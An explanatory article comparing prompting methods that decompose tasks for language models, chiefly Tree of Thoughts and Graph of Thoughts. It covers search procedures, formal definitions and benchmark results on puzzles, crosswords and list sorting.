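# Sequential and parallel task decomposition in LLM reasoning: Tree of Thoughts, Graph of Thoughts and Branch-Solve-Merge compared

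## What does it mean to decompose a task for a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and it writes a reply. Some problems are too long or complex for a model to get right all at once. Since 2022, researchers have designed prompting methods for task decomposition, which means having the model solve such a problem in pieces, without retraining it. The pieces may be numbered steps inside a single reply, or dozens of separate requests sent by an ordinary computer program that collects the replies.

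Three methods decompose tasks in different ways. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, May 2023) has a model propose several possible next steps, judge them and continue from the best. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, August 2023) lets one step draw on several earlier ones, so that separate lines of work can be combined. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, October 2023) has the model itself list independent parts of a task, solve each separately and merge the answers.

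### Calls, tokens and chains of thought

A call is one request to a model together with the text that comes back. Models handle text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and they write a reply one token at a time from left to right. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the probability of a text x of n tokens is a product:

p(x) = p(x[1]) · p(x[2] | x[1]) · … · p(x[n] | x[1], …, x[n−1])

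A language model generates each token based on all the tokens before it, including those it has already written. Longer replies take more time to generate. They also cost more with models such as GPT-4 because, as Saha and colleagues point out, providers charge per token generated.

The simplest way to use a call is direct prompting, or input-output prompting, in which the model receives a question and returns an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With a direct prompt, the model answered 27. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few worked solutions, and the model writes out its own steps in the same way. With this kind of prompt, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

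Wei and colleagues found that models scored much higher on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, when they wrote out reasoning steps before the answer. This is what one would expect if the later text uses the earlier results. They also tested two other explanations. To see whether models benefit just from producing more tokens before they answer, they had them write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. To see whether the worked examples just help models recall relevant knowledge, they put the answer first and the reasoning after it. Both variants scored about the same as direct prompting. The benefit of writing out steps also grew with the difficulty of the problem. The largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, but scores barely changed or fell on problems that take a single operation and so have nothing to decompose.

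A slip in an early step of a chain can spoil everything after it. To address this, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many independent chains for the same question and took the most common final answer. If two of three chains about a woman who sells eggs end in $18, the method returns $18. It relies on correct chains agreeing with each other more often than mistaken ones do. Sampling 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, a large gain for the models of 2022. Voting only works when answers can match, so it can't choose among 40 essays on the same topic.

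### Solving subproblems in order

In chain-of-thought prompting, any division of the problem happens within the model's written reasoning, while least-to-most prompting makes it a separate stage. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., 2022) describes a version in which the controlling program first prompts the model to break the problem into a list of simpler subproblems. The program then sends one call per subproblem, in order, and ends with the original question. Each prompt includes the earlier subproblems and the model's answers to them.

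One of their examples runs as follows. Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do they have together? The subproblem is how many apples Anna has, and the answer is 7. Only with the 7 in hand can the model work out that 5 + 7 = 12. (For problems this short, the list and the solutions fit into a single reply.)

Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting on a toy task in which the model must join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The model first solves "think, machine" to get "ke", then adds the "g". The prompts showed lists of two and three words, and the test lists were longer. With a model from the GPT-3 family, least-to-most prompting scored 94.0% on four-word lists and chain of thought scored 84.2%. On twelve-word lists, they scored 74.0% and 31.8%.

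On GSM8K the gap nearly closed, at 62.4% against 60.9%, though it was wider on problems that take five steps or more (45.2% against 39.1%). The gap narrowed because finding the subproblems is the main difficulty in a word problem, whereas splitting a list of words into shorter lists is trivial. Almost every GSM8K problem that the method failed became solvable once a person supplied the right decomposition. Prompts that teach decomposition also transfer poorly to other kinds of problems. Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt written for arithmetic did not teach the model to break down a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

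Plan-and-solve prompting gets a similar effect from one instruction. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked at 100 arithmetic problems that GPT-3 had tackled when told only to think step by step, and found that it had left out a necessary step in 12 of them. They replaced that instruction with a longer one telling the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. The model does both in the same reply, and a short second call only extracts the final number. One problem gives Grace's weight as 125 pounds and asks for the combined weight of Grace and Alex. The model works out Alex's weight, 498 pounds, and then adds the two to get 623.

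Average accuracy across six arithmetic benchmarks rose from 70.4% with the original "step by step" instruction to 72.9% with an instruction to plan. It reached 76.7% when the instruction also told the model to pick out the relevant numbers and calculate carefully, so most of the improvement came from this extra guidance. But telling the model to pick out the numbers without telling it to plan did worse than the original instruction.

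Least-to-most and plan-and-solve differ in how many calls they make, but in both, later steps see earlier results. Zhou and colleagues stress that the subquestions in least-to-most usually depend on one another and have a fixed order, unlike those in a 2020 system by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which split a question into independent subquestions, answered each separately and then combined the answers. Splitting a task into independent parts remained less common. Saha and colleagues, who introduced Branch-Solve-Merge, noted that most earlier decomposition methods focused on commonsense, symbolic or mathematical reasoning, where sequential decomposition helps. They applied their method to two other kinds of task, judging which of two chatbot answers is better and writing a story that must include given concepts.

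### Alternatives and parts

Diagrams of these methods tend to look alike, with lines that fan out from a starting point, but the lines can mean different things. Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, that researchers usually branch either to divide a task or to sample several attempts and so raise the chance of a good one.

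Some branches are alternatives, or separate attempts at the same step or problem, such as the 40 chains of self-consistency. Only one of them has to succeed. Other branches are parts, or subtasks, such as finding how many apples Anna has in the problem about Elsa and Anna. The final answer needs the result of every part, so all of them have to succeed.

Classical artificial intelligence represents problem decomposition with an and–or tree. Suppose you can solve a problem P by solving either S or both Q and R. The choice between these two ways is an OR. The pair Q and R is an AND, which the diagram marks with an arc across their two lines.

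In these terms, Tree of Thoughts mainly searches over OR branches. Yao and colleagues trace the approach to Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who began describing problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions in the 1950s. Branch-Solve-Merge relies on AND branches, and Graph of Thoughts can combine both kinds in the same graph.

Adding alternatives makes success more likely, while adding parts of the same difficulty makes it less likely. Suppose each branch is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. With five alternatives, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. With five parts, the chance that all are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

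In practice, repeated attempts at a whole task have less of an advantage over dividing it into parts. Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so they are not independent, and one right answer among five is of little use unless a vote, a program or a further call can pick it out. The only reason to divide a task is that a model that fails at the whole may manage each smaller part nearly every time. Dividing also adds another step that can fail, the merge, which combines the results of the parts.

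The literature does not always distinguish alternative attempts at a task from parts of it. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates trees whose branches compete from trees whose end points must all contribute to the answer, yet it groups self-consistency and Branch-Solve-Merge together as parallel structures. The grouping is fair as a description of shape, since both methods start several paths together, run them separately and join them at the end. But losing one of five sampled chains in self-consistency will probably not change the vote, whereas losing one of five parts in Branch-Solve-Merge leaves the answer incomplete.

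### Dependencies, total work and waiting time

Some steps in a task depend on others, meaning that they need the others' results. These dependencies determine which steps must wait.

Making a pasta dinner can be split into five steps: chopping vegetables (5 minutes), simmering them into a sauce (20 minutes), boiling water (10 minutes), cooking the pasta in it (10 minutes), and combining the pasta and sauce once both are ready (2 minutes). The sauce depends on the chopping and the pasta depends on the boiling water, but the sauce and the pasta do not depend on each other. Drawing an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it produces a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. It is directed because each arrow points one way, and acyclic because following the arrows never leads back to an earlier step.

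A cook who did one task at a time would need 47 minutes to make the dinner. With enough cooks and burners, it takes 27 minutes, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps (chopping, simmering and combining). Adding another cook would not shorten this, and neither would cooking the pasta faster, because the pasta is already done before the sauce.

A language model's task can be drawn as the same kind of graph. In the survey by Besta and colleagues, each node is a thought, meaning a unit of intermediate text such as an equation, a plan or a sorted list, and each arrow is a dependency. Several methods have the model revise its own work, which could be drawn as a loop. The survey instead treats a revised paragraph as a new node that depends on the old one, so the two form a chain.

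A method can also run steps in sequence when the task doesn't require it. Least-to-most prompting processes a list of words one at a time to join their last letters, but the last letter of "learning" does not depend on the last letter of "machine". A program could look up all the letters at once and then join them.

For a user who pays per token, the total work determines the cost, while the longest dependent path determines the shortest possible wait. Forty self-consistency chains cost about forty times as much as one, but if they all run at the same time, the answer arrives about as soon as the slowest chain finishes. Skeleton-of-Thought, another method in the survey, uses parallel calls to shorten the wait for a long answer. A first call writes a short list of points that the model can answer independently, and parallel calls then expand them. The model still has to write the whole answer.

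Total work can also grow much faster than waiting time. *Reasoning Topology Matters* (2026) gives the work for a chain of d steps as O(d), and for a tree with b branches at every step as O(bᵈ). With five alternatives at each of three steps, a full tree has 125 endpoints, each only three steps from the start. Methods that search among alternatives therefore discard most of them along the way.

Splitting a task into parallel chains shortens the wait, but the last thought in each chain can draw on fewer earlier ones. *Graph of Thoughts* shows this tradeoff by holding the total number of thoughts fixed. Suppose the budget is 40 thoughts. A single chain needs 40 steps in sequence, and its last thought can draw on the 39 before it. Four separate chains of ten, run in parallel, finish in a quarter of the time, but the last thought in each can draw only on the nine before it in its own chain.

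## How does Tree of Thoughts search among alternatives?

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A player can combine two of the numbers, look at the three that remain, and start again if those look hopeless. A model that answers with a chain of thought writes three equations in a row, so it can't reach 24 after a bad first equation. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first equation.

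Tree of Thoughts hands this trial and error to an ordinary program, which has the model propose equations and judge them in separate calls.

### States and thoughts

The program keeps track of states. A state is the input together with the thoughts so far, which Yao and colleagues write as

s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]

where x is the problem and each z is a thought. The search starts from the state [x], with no thoughts yet. Adding one thought to a state gives a new state one level further down the tree. In the puzzle above, adding the thought "10 − 4 = 6" to the input gives a state in which the numbers 6, 9 and 13 remain.

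The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program must include the relevant parts of the state in each prompt. For the Game of 24, it passes on only the remaining numbers. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) describes a division of labor in which the program holds the tree and controls the search, while the model generates and judges text when called.

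Applying Tree of Thoughts to a new task requires four design choices: how large a thought is, how the model generates thoughts, how it evaluates them, and how the program searches among them.

A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good and different candidates, but large enough for it to judge whether a candidate helps. A whole book is too large to write coherently in one go, and a single token is usually too small to judge. Yao and colleagues used one equation as a thought in the Game of 24, one word in crosswords, and a short writing plan in a creative writing task.

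The model can generate candidates independently or as a list. For independent samples, the program sends the same prompt several times and relies on randomness to vary the replies. This works well for long thoughts such as paragraphs, which rarely come out the same twice. Short thoughts such as equations would often repeat, so the model lists several proposals in one reply and can take the earlier ones into account as it generates each new one. Sharon cautions that such lists are often less varied than independent samples, because models trained to give answers that people prefer tend to fall back on a few likely lines of reasoning. A list without exact duplicates can therefore still miss an unusual step that a puzzle needs.

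The evaluator is usually the same model with a different prompt. It can score each state separately, from 1 to 10 or with a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It may look a few steps ahead (5, 5 and 14 add up to 24) or use common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). Alternatively, it can compare all the candidates in one prompt and vote for the most promising, which suits qualities that are hard to score one candidate at a time, such as the coherence of a passage. With either method, the program can prompt the model several times and add up the results. Yao and colleagues point out that these judgments only need to be roughly right, because they are only used to guide the search.

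That leaves the search itself. Yao and colleagues tried two textbook procedures, breadth-first search for short problems and depth-first search for longer ones.

### Breadth-first search in the Game of 24

Breadth-first search goes through the tree one level at a time and keeps the b best states at each level. It runs as follows for a problem x that takes T steps:

1. Start with a set that contains only the state [x].
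2. For each state in the set, have the model generate up to k next thoughts. Each thought produces one candidate state.
3. Have the evaluator rate all the candidates.
4. Keep the b candidates with the highest ratings and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the states contain T thoughts, then have the model write an answer from the best one.

The program rates at most b × k candidates at each level, however deep the tree goes. Sharon notes that this procedure is really beam search, since a true breadth-first search would keep every state. The program can't return to a state it has discarded, even if all the states it kept turn out to be dead ends.

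The Game of 24 shows why it helps to discard states. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can give up to six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are up to 36 possible first equations. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) reports that the full trees for these puzzles contain 3,698 states on average. The game is a useful test because a language model would need thousands of calls to check all of these states, though a conventional program can do so almost instantly.

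The table below shows a few branches for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The equations are from Yao and colleagues, and the ratings are what a competent evaluator might give.

| Level | Earlier equation | New equation | Numbers left | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible |
| 1 | none | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe |
| 1 | none | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | maybe |
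| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | impossible |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 3 | 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | impossible |
| 3 | 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | sure |

At the first level, one state to evaluate is 10, 13 and 13. In the example that Yao and colleagues print, the evaluator tries (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, then rates the state "impossible" because the numbers are too big. The rating is correct, although two failed attempts don't prove it. For 6, 9 and 13, the evaluator might find 6 × (13 − 9) and answer "sure". If it doesn't, an answer of "maybe" is enough to keep the state in the search.

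At the second level, 7 and 9 can't make 24 in a single operation, but 4 and 6 can. The third level produces 4 × 6 = 24, and the model then combines the three equations into the expression (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The program collects three ratings of each state, converts them into numbers and adds them. If "sure" is worth 2, "maybe" 1 and "impossible" 0, a state rated "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" scores 3, the same as a state rated "maybe" three times. One mistaken "impossible" therefore doesn't necessarily eliminate a state.

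Two of the states in the table have 4 and 6 left. They contain the same two subtractions in a different order, but the program treats them as different states, so they can take up two of the b places. In this game, a program could easily compare the remaining numbers and drop the duplicate. But for text in general, Sharon lists detecting such duplicates as an open problem.

### How many puzzles did the tree solve?

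Yao and colleagues took their puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve them. In May 2023, they tested GPT-4 on the 100 puzzles ranked 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency with 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct prompting with up to 10 revisions | 27% |
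| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 74% |

With b = 1, the program keeps only one state at each level, so it has no other state to continue from if that one fails. It still solved 45% of the puzzles, against 4% for chain of thought. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model propose several equations and rate them before choosing one. Keeping five states instead of one added another 29 percentage points.

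Self-consistency did poorly because only 4% of chains were right, so the most common answer was usually wrong. The revision method did better, but the program told the model each time its equation was wrong. Tree of Thoughts relied on the model's own ratings during its search.

The "best of 100" rows count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right. This standard is realistic here because a few lines of code can check whether an equation equals 24.

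If each chain had an independent 4% chance of solving every puzzle, 100 chains would together solve 98% of the puzzles. They solved only 49%, which means that GPT-4's successes were concentrated in certain puzzles and it failed repeatedly on others. The tree solved at least 25 puzzles that none of the 100 chains solved.

Tree search cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains, but the cost per solved puzzle was nearly the same, at about $1.00 and $0.96. The budgets were not equal, since $0.74 would have paid for about 157 chains. But the first 100 chains had failed to solve about half of the puzzles, so another 57 would probably not have closed the 25-point gap in success rate.

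The exact score also depends on chance. Princeton NLP's *tree of thoughts llm*, the code that accompanies the paper, includes a later run of the same experiment that scored 69% instead of 74%. With 100 puzzles, a five-point difference between two runs is unremarkable, and it is small compared with the gap between the tree and a single chain. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) has since improved on the method with a tree search that solved 81% of its Game of 24 puzzles using fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts.

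### Voting on plans and passages

Whether an equation makes 24 can be checked exactly. To see whether Tree of Thoughts also works without such a check, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of the sentences. One set included "It caught him off guard that space smelled of seared steak" and a sentence about doing handstands.

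The tree for this task has two levels. GPT-4 writes five plans independently and votes five times on which is best. The program keeps the winner (b = 1), and GPT-4 writes five passages from that plan and votes five more times to choose the best passage. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a programming tutorial, shows how the program separates the two levels. The program cuts off the model's reply at the word "Passage:", which leaves only a plan, and later adds the winning plan to the prompt so that the model continues from there.

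For the set with the handstand and the steak, one plan explained how to do a handstand and then switched to a story about an astronaut, and it got no votes. Another plan presented all four sentences as topics in an odd self-help book and won with three of the five votes.

GPT-4 also graded the finished passages for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. Direct prompting averaged 6.19, chain of thought 6.93 and Tree of Thoughts 7.56. These grades deserve some caution because GPT-4 had also picked the winners within the tree, which should favor Tree of Thoughts when GPT-4 does the grading. Human readers also favored Tree of Thoughts over chain of thought. Out of 100 pairs, they preferred the tree's passage in 41 and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. The readers were some of the paper's authors, but they did not know which method had produced which passage.

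On this task, revising a complete draft improved the GPT-4 grades about as much as choosing among plans did. When the model wrote one passage directly and then revised it up to five times, the average rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's. Revising the tree's passages raised their average to 7.91. The tree cost about $0.32 per passage, compared with $0.07 for chain of thought.

Tree of Thoughts writes the task's four paragraphs together rather than separately. It generates five candidate passages, each containing all four paragraphs, and the program keeps one.

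### Depth-first search in crosswords

Breadth-first search suits the Game of 24 because every solution takes exactly three steps. A five-by-five crossword has ten words to fill in, and a wrong word may not cause trouble until several steps later. For these puzzles, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it seems worthwhile before trying another.

From the current state, the model proposes next thoughts, and the program sorts them from most to least promising. It adds the first thought and has the evaluator rate the new state. If the rating is above a set threshold, the program repeats the process from the new state. If not, it prunes the state, abandoning it and everything that could follow from it, and tries the next proposal. When no proposals are left, the program backtracks to the previous state and tries the remaining proposals there. Once a path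 reaches the maximum number of steps, the program records the result.

In the crosswords, a thought is one word for one clue. The program prompts the model five times for proposals and its confidence in each, then combines the answers into one ranking. To evaluate a board, it goes through each open clue, gives the model the letters already in place, and has it assess whether any word could fit. If the model answers "impossible" for any clue, the program prunes the board.

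One board in the paper has "tasks" in the first row, "motor" in the second and "salon" in the fourth. The word in the first column must therefore fit the pattern t, m, blank, s, blank, and its clue is "To heap". GPT-4 classifies this as impossible, and the program prunes the board. "Amass" would fit the clue, the m and the s, so the mistake is probably "tasks". Because a new word may not change letters already on the board, the program can only correct this by backtracking to a state without "tasks".

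Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on 20 puzzles, allowing up to 100 search steps for each. They also removed or changed individual components to see what each contributed.

| Version | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree, best board it reached | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
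| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Tree of Thoughts solved four of the 20 puzzles. Its search reached the correct board in seven, but the program submits the board with the most words filled in, and in three cases that was a different board. With a better rule for choosing the final board, it would have solved those three as well, without any further search.

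Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%, not far above chain of thought. This version could overwrite earlier words, but it always chose the most promising word and had at most 20 steps. The shorter search may therefore explain some of the drop.

The results on pruning are more mixed. Crosswords of this size use rare and obsolete words, and GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct boards. For example, it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues turned pruning off, the search reached the correct board in four puzzles, three of which the full version could not solve within 100 steps. However, it submitted only one of the four, and its average scores were lower because it spent so many steps on hopeless boards. Pruning therefore helped overall, but it kept the search from solving some solvable puzzles, because the program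 never returns to a pruned branch, even when it backtracks.

### Is the generator or the evaluator the weak point?

Since generation and evaluation happen in separate calls, a different model can do each. Yao and colleagues tried this on the Game of 24 with GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5.

| Generator | Evaluator | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
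| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Replacing the evaluator with the weaker model lowered the score by 10 points, and replacing the generator lowered it by 43. A user who wants to save money could therefore use a cheaper model for rating and the better one for proposing equations.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, examined the same question with open models of different sizes, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They replaced either the generator or the evaluator with a simulated model whose accuracy they could set, and varied the real model in the other role. In the Game of 24, larger generators did much better, while the size of the evaluator made almost no difference. Fewer than 25% of the generators' proposals for the first two equations could still lead to 24, whereas at the third step the share was 78% even for the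 smallest model. With a strong generator, Tree of Thoughts solved 33.7% of the puzzles, compared with 3.5% for the simpler prompts. With a weak generator, it brought no improvement.

An evaluator can only choose among the proposals it receives, which helps to explain these results. Evaluation is easy in the Game of 24, where a little arithmetic is enough to test a state. It is harder in the crosswords, where it requires knowledge of rare words and mistakes leave solvable puzzles unsolved. Whether proposal or evaluation limits the method therefore depends on the task.

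### Where search adds little

Yao and colleagues chose the three main tasks because GPT-4 did badly on them. They also tried the method on 100 questions each from GSM8K and StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-4 sampled five strategies and voted for one, then sampled five solutions and voted again. Tree of Thoughts scored 90% on GSM8K and 83% on StrategyQA, compared with 86% and 82% for chain of thought.

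With 100 questions, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Yao and colleagues explain that GPT-4 could already solve most of the GSM8K problems in one pass, and that StrategyQA mainly requires factual knowledge. Comparing five ways to reason about a question won't supply a fact the model lacks.

### What the tree leaves to people

In Tree of Thoughts, people rather than the model decide how to divide a problem. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues defined a thought as one equation, split each solution into three thoughts, and had the evaluator answer "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". They also wrote the prompts and chose the search procedure, the number of states to keep and the limit on steps. They had to redo nearly all of this for crosswords. Much of the knowledge about how to approach each task therefore came from them, whereas the prompts for direct prompting and chain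 of thought contained only a few worked examples or a short instruction.

The steps along any one path are also sequential, because the model can't propose a second equation until the first has determined which numbers are left. The program can have the model rate all the candidates at one level in parallel, but it needs those ratings before starting the next level.

Separate branches in Tree of Thoughts can't combine their results, because each state continues exactly one earlier state. If one passage has the best opening and another has the best ending, the program has to choose one passage.

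## How does Graph of Thoughts split a task and merge the results?

A Graph of Thoughts program can put two drafts of a passage into one prompt and have the model write a third from them, instead of choosing between the two. Besta and colleagues call this step aggregation. When a program has divided a task into parts, the same step can merge the partial results, such as the two sorted halves of a list.

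### The formal model

*Graph of Thoughts* defines the method as a tuple of four components:

(G, 𝒯, ℰ, ℛ)

G is the graph of thoughts, 𝒯 is the set of transformations that can change it, ℰ is the evaluator that scores thoughts, and ℛ is the ranking function that picks the best ones.

The graph is a pair G = (V, E). Each vertex in V is a thought. An edge (t₁, t₂) in E means that the program gave the model t₁ as direct input for writing t₂.

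The evaluator is a function ℰ(v, G, p_θ), where v is the thought to score and p_θ is the language model. It takes the whole graph G as input because some scores depend on how a thought compares with others. A model, a program or a person can score the thoughts. The ranking function ℛ(G, p_θ, h) returns the h best thoughts, usually those with the highest scores.

A transformation adds new vertices V⁺ and edges E⁺ to the graph, and can also remove old ones, V⁻ and E⁻:

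V′ = (V ∪ V⁺) \ V⁻ and E′ = (E ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻

The three main transformations differ in what they add.

| Transformation | New vertices | New edges | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | v₁⁺, …, vₖ⁺ | (v, v₁⁺), …, (v, vₖ⁺) | Sort the same piece five times |
| Refinement | none | (v, v) | Correct a list that has a mistake |
| Aggregation | v⁺ | (v₁, v⁺), …, (vₖ, v⁺) | Merge two sorted pieces |

Generation produces each new thought from a single earlier one, as in self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts. Refinement changes a thought in place, written in the formula as a loop from the thought to itself.

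A tree cannot contain an aggregated thought, because a thought that merges k others has k incoming edges and a vertex in a tree has at most one.

Aggregation can combine parts, such as the two sorted halves of a list, or alternatives, such as three drafts of the same contract. If merging alternatives fails, the program can use one of them instead.

### The plan and the record

Before a run, the user writes a plan called the Graph of Operations, which specifies the operations the program will carry out, their order, and which ones supply input to which others. The code published by Besta and colleagues includes a short plan that sorts a list in one pass. Its three operations generate a sorted list, score it by counting its errors, and check it against the correct result.

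During the run, the program keeps a second structure, the Graph Reasoning State. It records which operations have finished, what thoughts they produced, and how those thoughts scored. A single operation in the plan can add ten thoughts to this record.

The record grows during the run, but the plan stays fixed. If the model sorts a piece badly five times, the program continues with the least faulty version, because the plan has no instruction to split that piece again. *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) classifies Graph of Thoughts as the only one of 15 prompting methods whose structure is entirely manual. Some successors to Graph of Thoughts build or change the graph during the run.

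### Sorting a list in pieces

The main example in *Graph of Thoughts* is sorting a list of digits from 0 to 9 with many repeats. The models Besta and colleagues tried could not reliably sort long lists because they wrote too many or too few copies of some digits.

The plan they wrote resembles merge sort, a textbook algorithm that sorts small pieces of a list and then merges them. For the list 7, 2, 5, 2, 9, 0, 5, 2, it would work as follows:

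1. **Split.** The model copies the list into two pieces, [7, 2, 5, 2] and [9, 0, 5, 2].
2. **Sort.** The model sorts each piece several times. For the first piece, it might write [2, 5, 7], which lacks a 2, and also [2, 2, 5, 7], which is correct.
3. **Select.** The program scores every version and keeps the best one of each piece, here [2, 2, 5, 7] and [0, 2, 5, 9].
4. **Merge.** The model merges the two pieces several times, and the program keeps the best result. The correct one is [0, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 7, 9].
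5. **Refine.** The model tries several times to correct the merged list, and the program again keeps the best version.

To score a list, the program computes its error scope. For an input list a and an output list b with m numbers, this is

error scope = X + Y

X = Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ⁻¹ sgn(max(bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁, 0))

Y = Σ_d |(copies of d in b) − (copies of d in a)|, for d from 0 to 9

X is the number of neighboring pairs in the wrong order. The function sgn turns any positive difference into 1, so 9 before 0 counts the same as 6 before 5. Y is the number of missing and extra digits.

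Suppose the merge step returns [0, 2, 2, 5, 7, 5, 9]. The 7 comes before a 5, so X = 1. The input has three 2s and the output has two, so Y = 1. The error scope is 2.

An error scope of 0 means the list is correct, since its digits are in order and it has the right number of each. A score above 0 can be misleading. If the model just wrote the two sorted pieces one after the other, as [2, 2, 5, 7, 0, 2, 5, 9], the only neighbors in the wrong order would be 7 and 0. The error scope would be 1, which is better than the faulty merge above, even though the model had not merged anything.

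### A complete run with 32 digits

Besta and colleagues print a full run on a list of 32 digits, with 31 replies from the model. After splitting the list correctly, the model sorted each half five times. For each half, one version was correct and the other four lacked the same digit. A majority vote would have chosen a wrong list both times, but the error scope picked out the correct one.

The model then made at least one error in each of its ten attempts to merge the two correct halves. The best attempt left out a single 1 and scored the same as writing one half after the other would have.

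In the refinement step, the program prompted the model ten times to correct the best merged list, whose only error was a missing 1. Eight of the results had more errors than before, one still had a single error, and one was correct. In the correct reply, the model wrote that the list was missing three 1s and eight other digits, but it still produced the right list.

One run isn't enough to establish how often each step fails, but it shows how much can depend on the evaluator. The model got the right answer in only one of five attempts at each half and one of ten attempts at refinement, and the program identified the correct attempt each time.

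### The four tasks

Besta and colleagues tested the method on four tasks.

| Task | What the program divides | How the model merges | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The list, into pieces of 16 digits | Interleaves two sorted lists | Digits out of order, missing or extra |
| Set intersection | The second set, into subsets of 16 | Appends one list to another | Elements missing, wrongly included or repeated |
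| Keyword counting | A text, into passages | Adds up the counts | Difference from the correct counts |
| Document merging | Nothing in the main version | Combines the best drafts | The model's ratings of redundancy and completeness |

Set intersection means finding the numbers that two sets have in common. The model compares each subset of the second set with the whole first set, and the merge only has to append the results. In the printed run, all ten merges were correct, while none of the ten in sorting were. The difficulty of merging therefore depends a great deal on the task.

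In keyword counting, the model counts how often a text names each country. One version splits the text into four passages, another into eight, and a third into single sentences. Countries are easier to count in shorter passages, but every call has to repeat the instructions and worked examples. With eight passages, this repeated text became a significant part of the cost. Besta and colleagues reduced it by using shorter examples for the shorter passages. In general, they advise dividing a task until the model can usually solve each part with a single prompt.

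In the document merging task, the model receives four partly overlapping non-disclosure agreements and has to write one agreement that keeps their content without repeating it. In the main version, it drafts the whole agreement several times, merges the three best drafts into a new one, and then refines the best result so far. A second version merges the agreements in two stages.

### Results with GPT-3.5

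Besta and colleagues ran the tests with GPT-3.5 because of their limited budget. They also tried Llama 2, but it was usually worse and too slow to produce enough results. They used 100 inputs for each task except document merging, which had 50.

"Graph of Thoughts" compares its method with direct prompting, chain of thought and two versions of Tree of Thoughts, one wide and shallow, with many attempts at each level, and the other narrower and deeper. The paper sets the number of thoughts for each method to bring their costs close together, although they still differ.

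For lists of 128 digits, the graph's median error was about 62% lower than the wide tree's, and it cost over 31% less. Compared with the deeper, narrower tree, the graph's advantage grew with the length of the list:

| Digits in the list | Median error of the graph compared with the deeper tree |
|---|---|
| 32 | Negligibly better |
| 64 | About 61% lower |
| 128 | About 69% lower |

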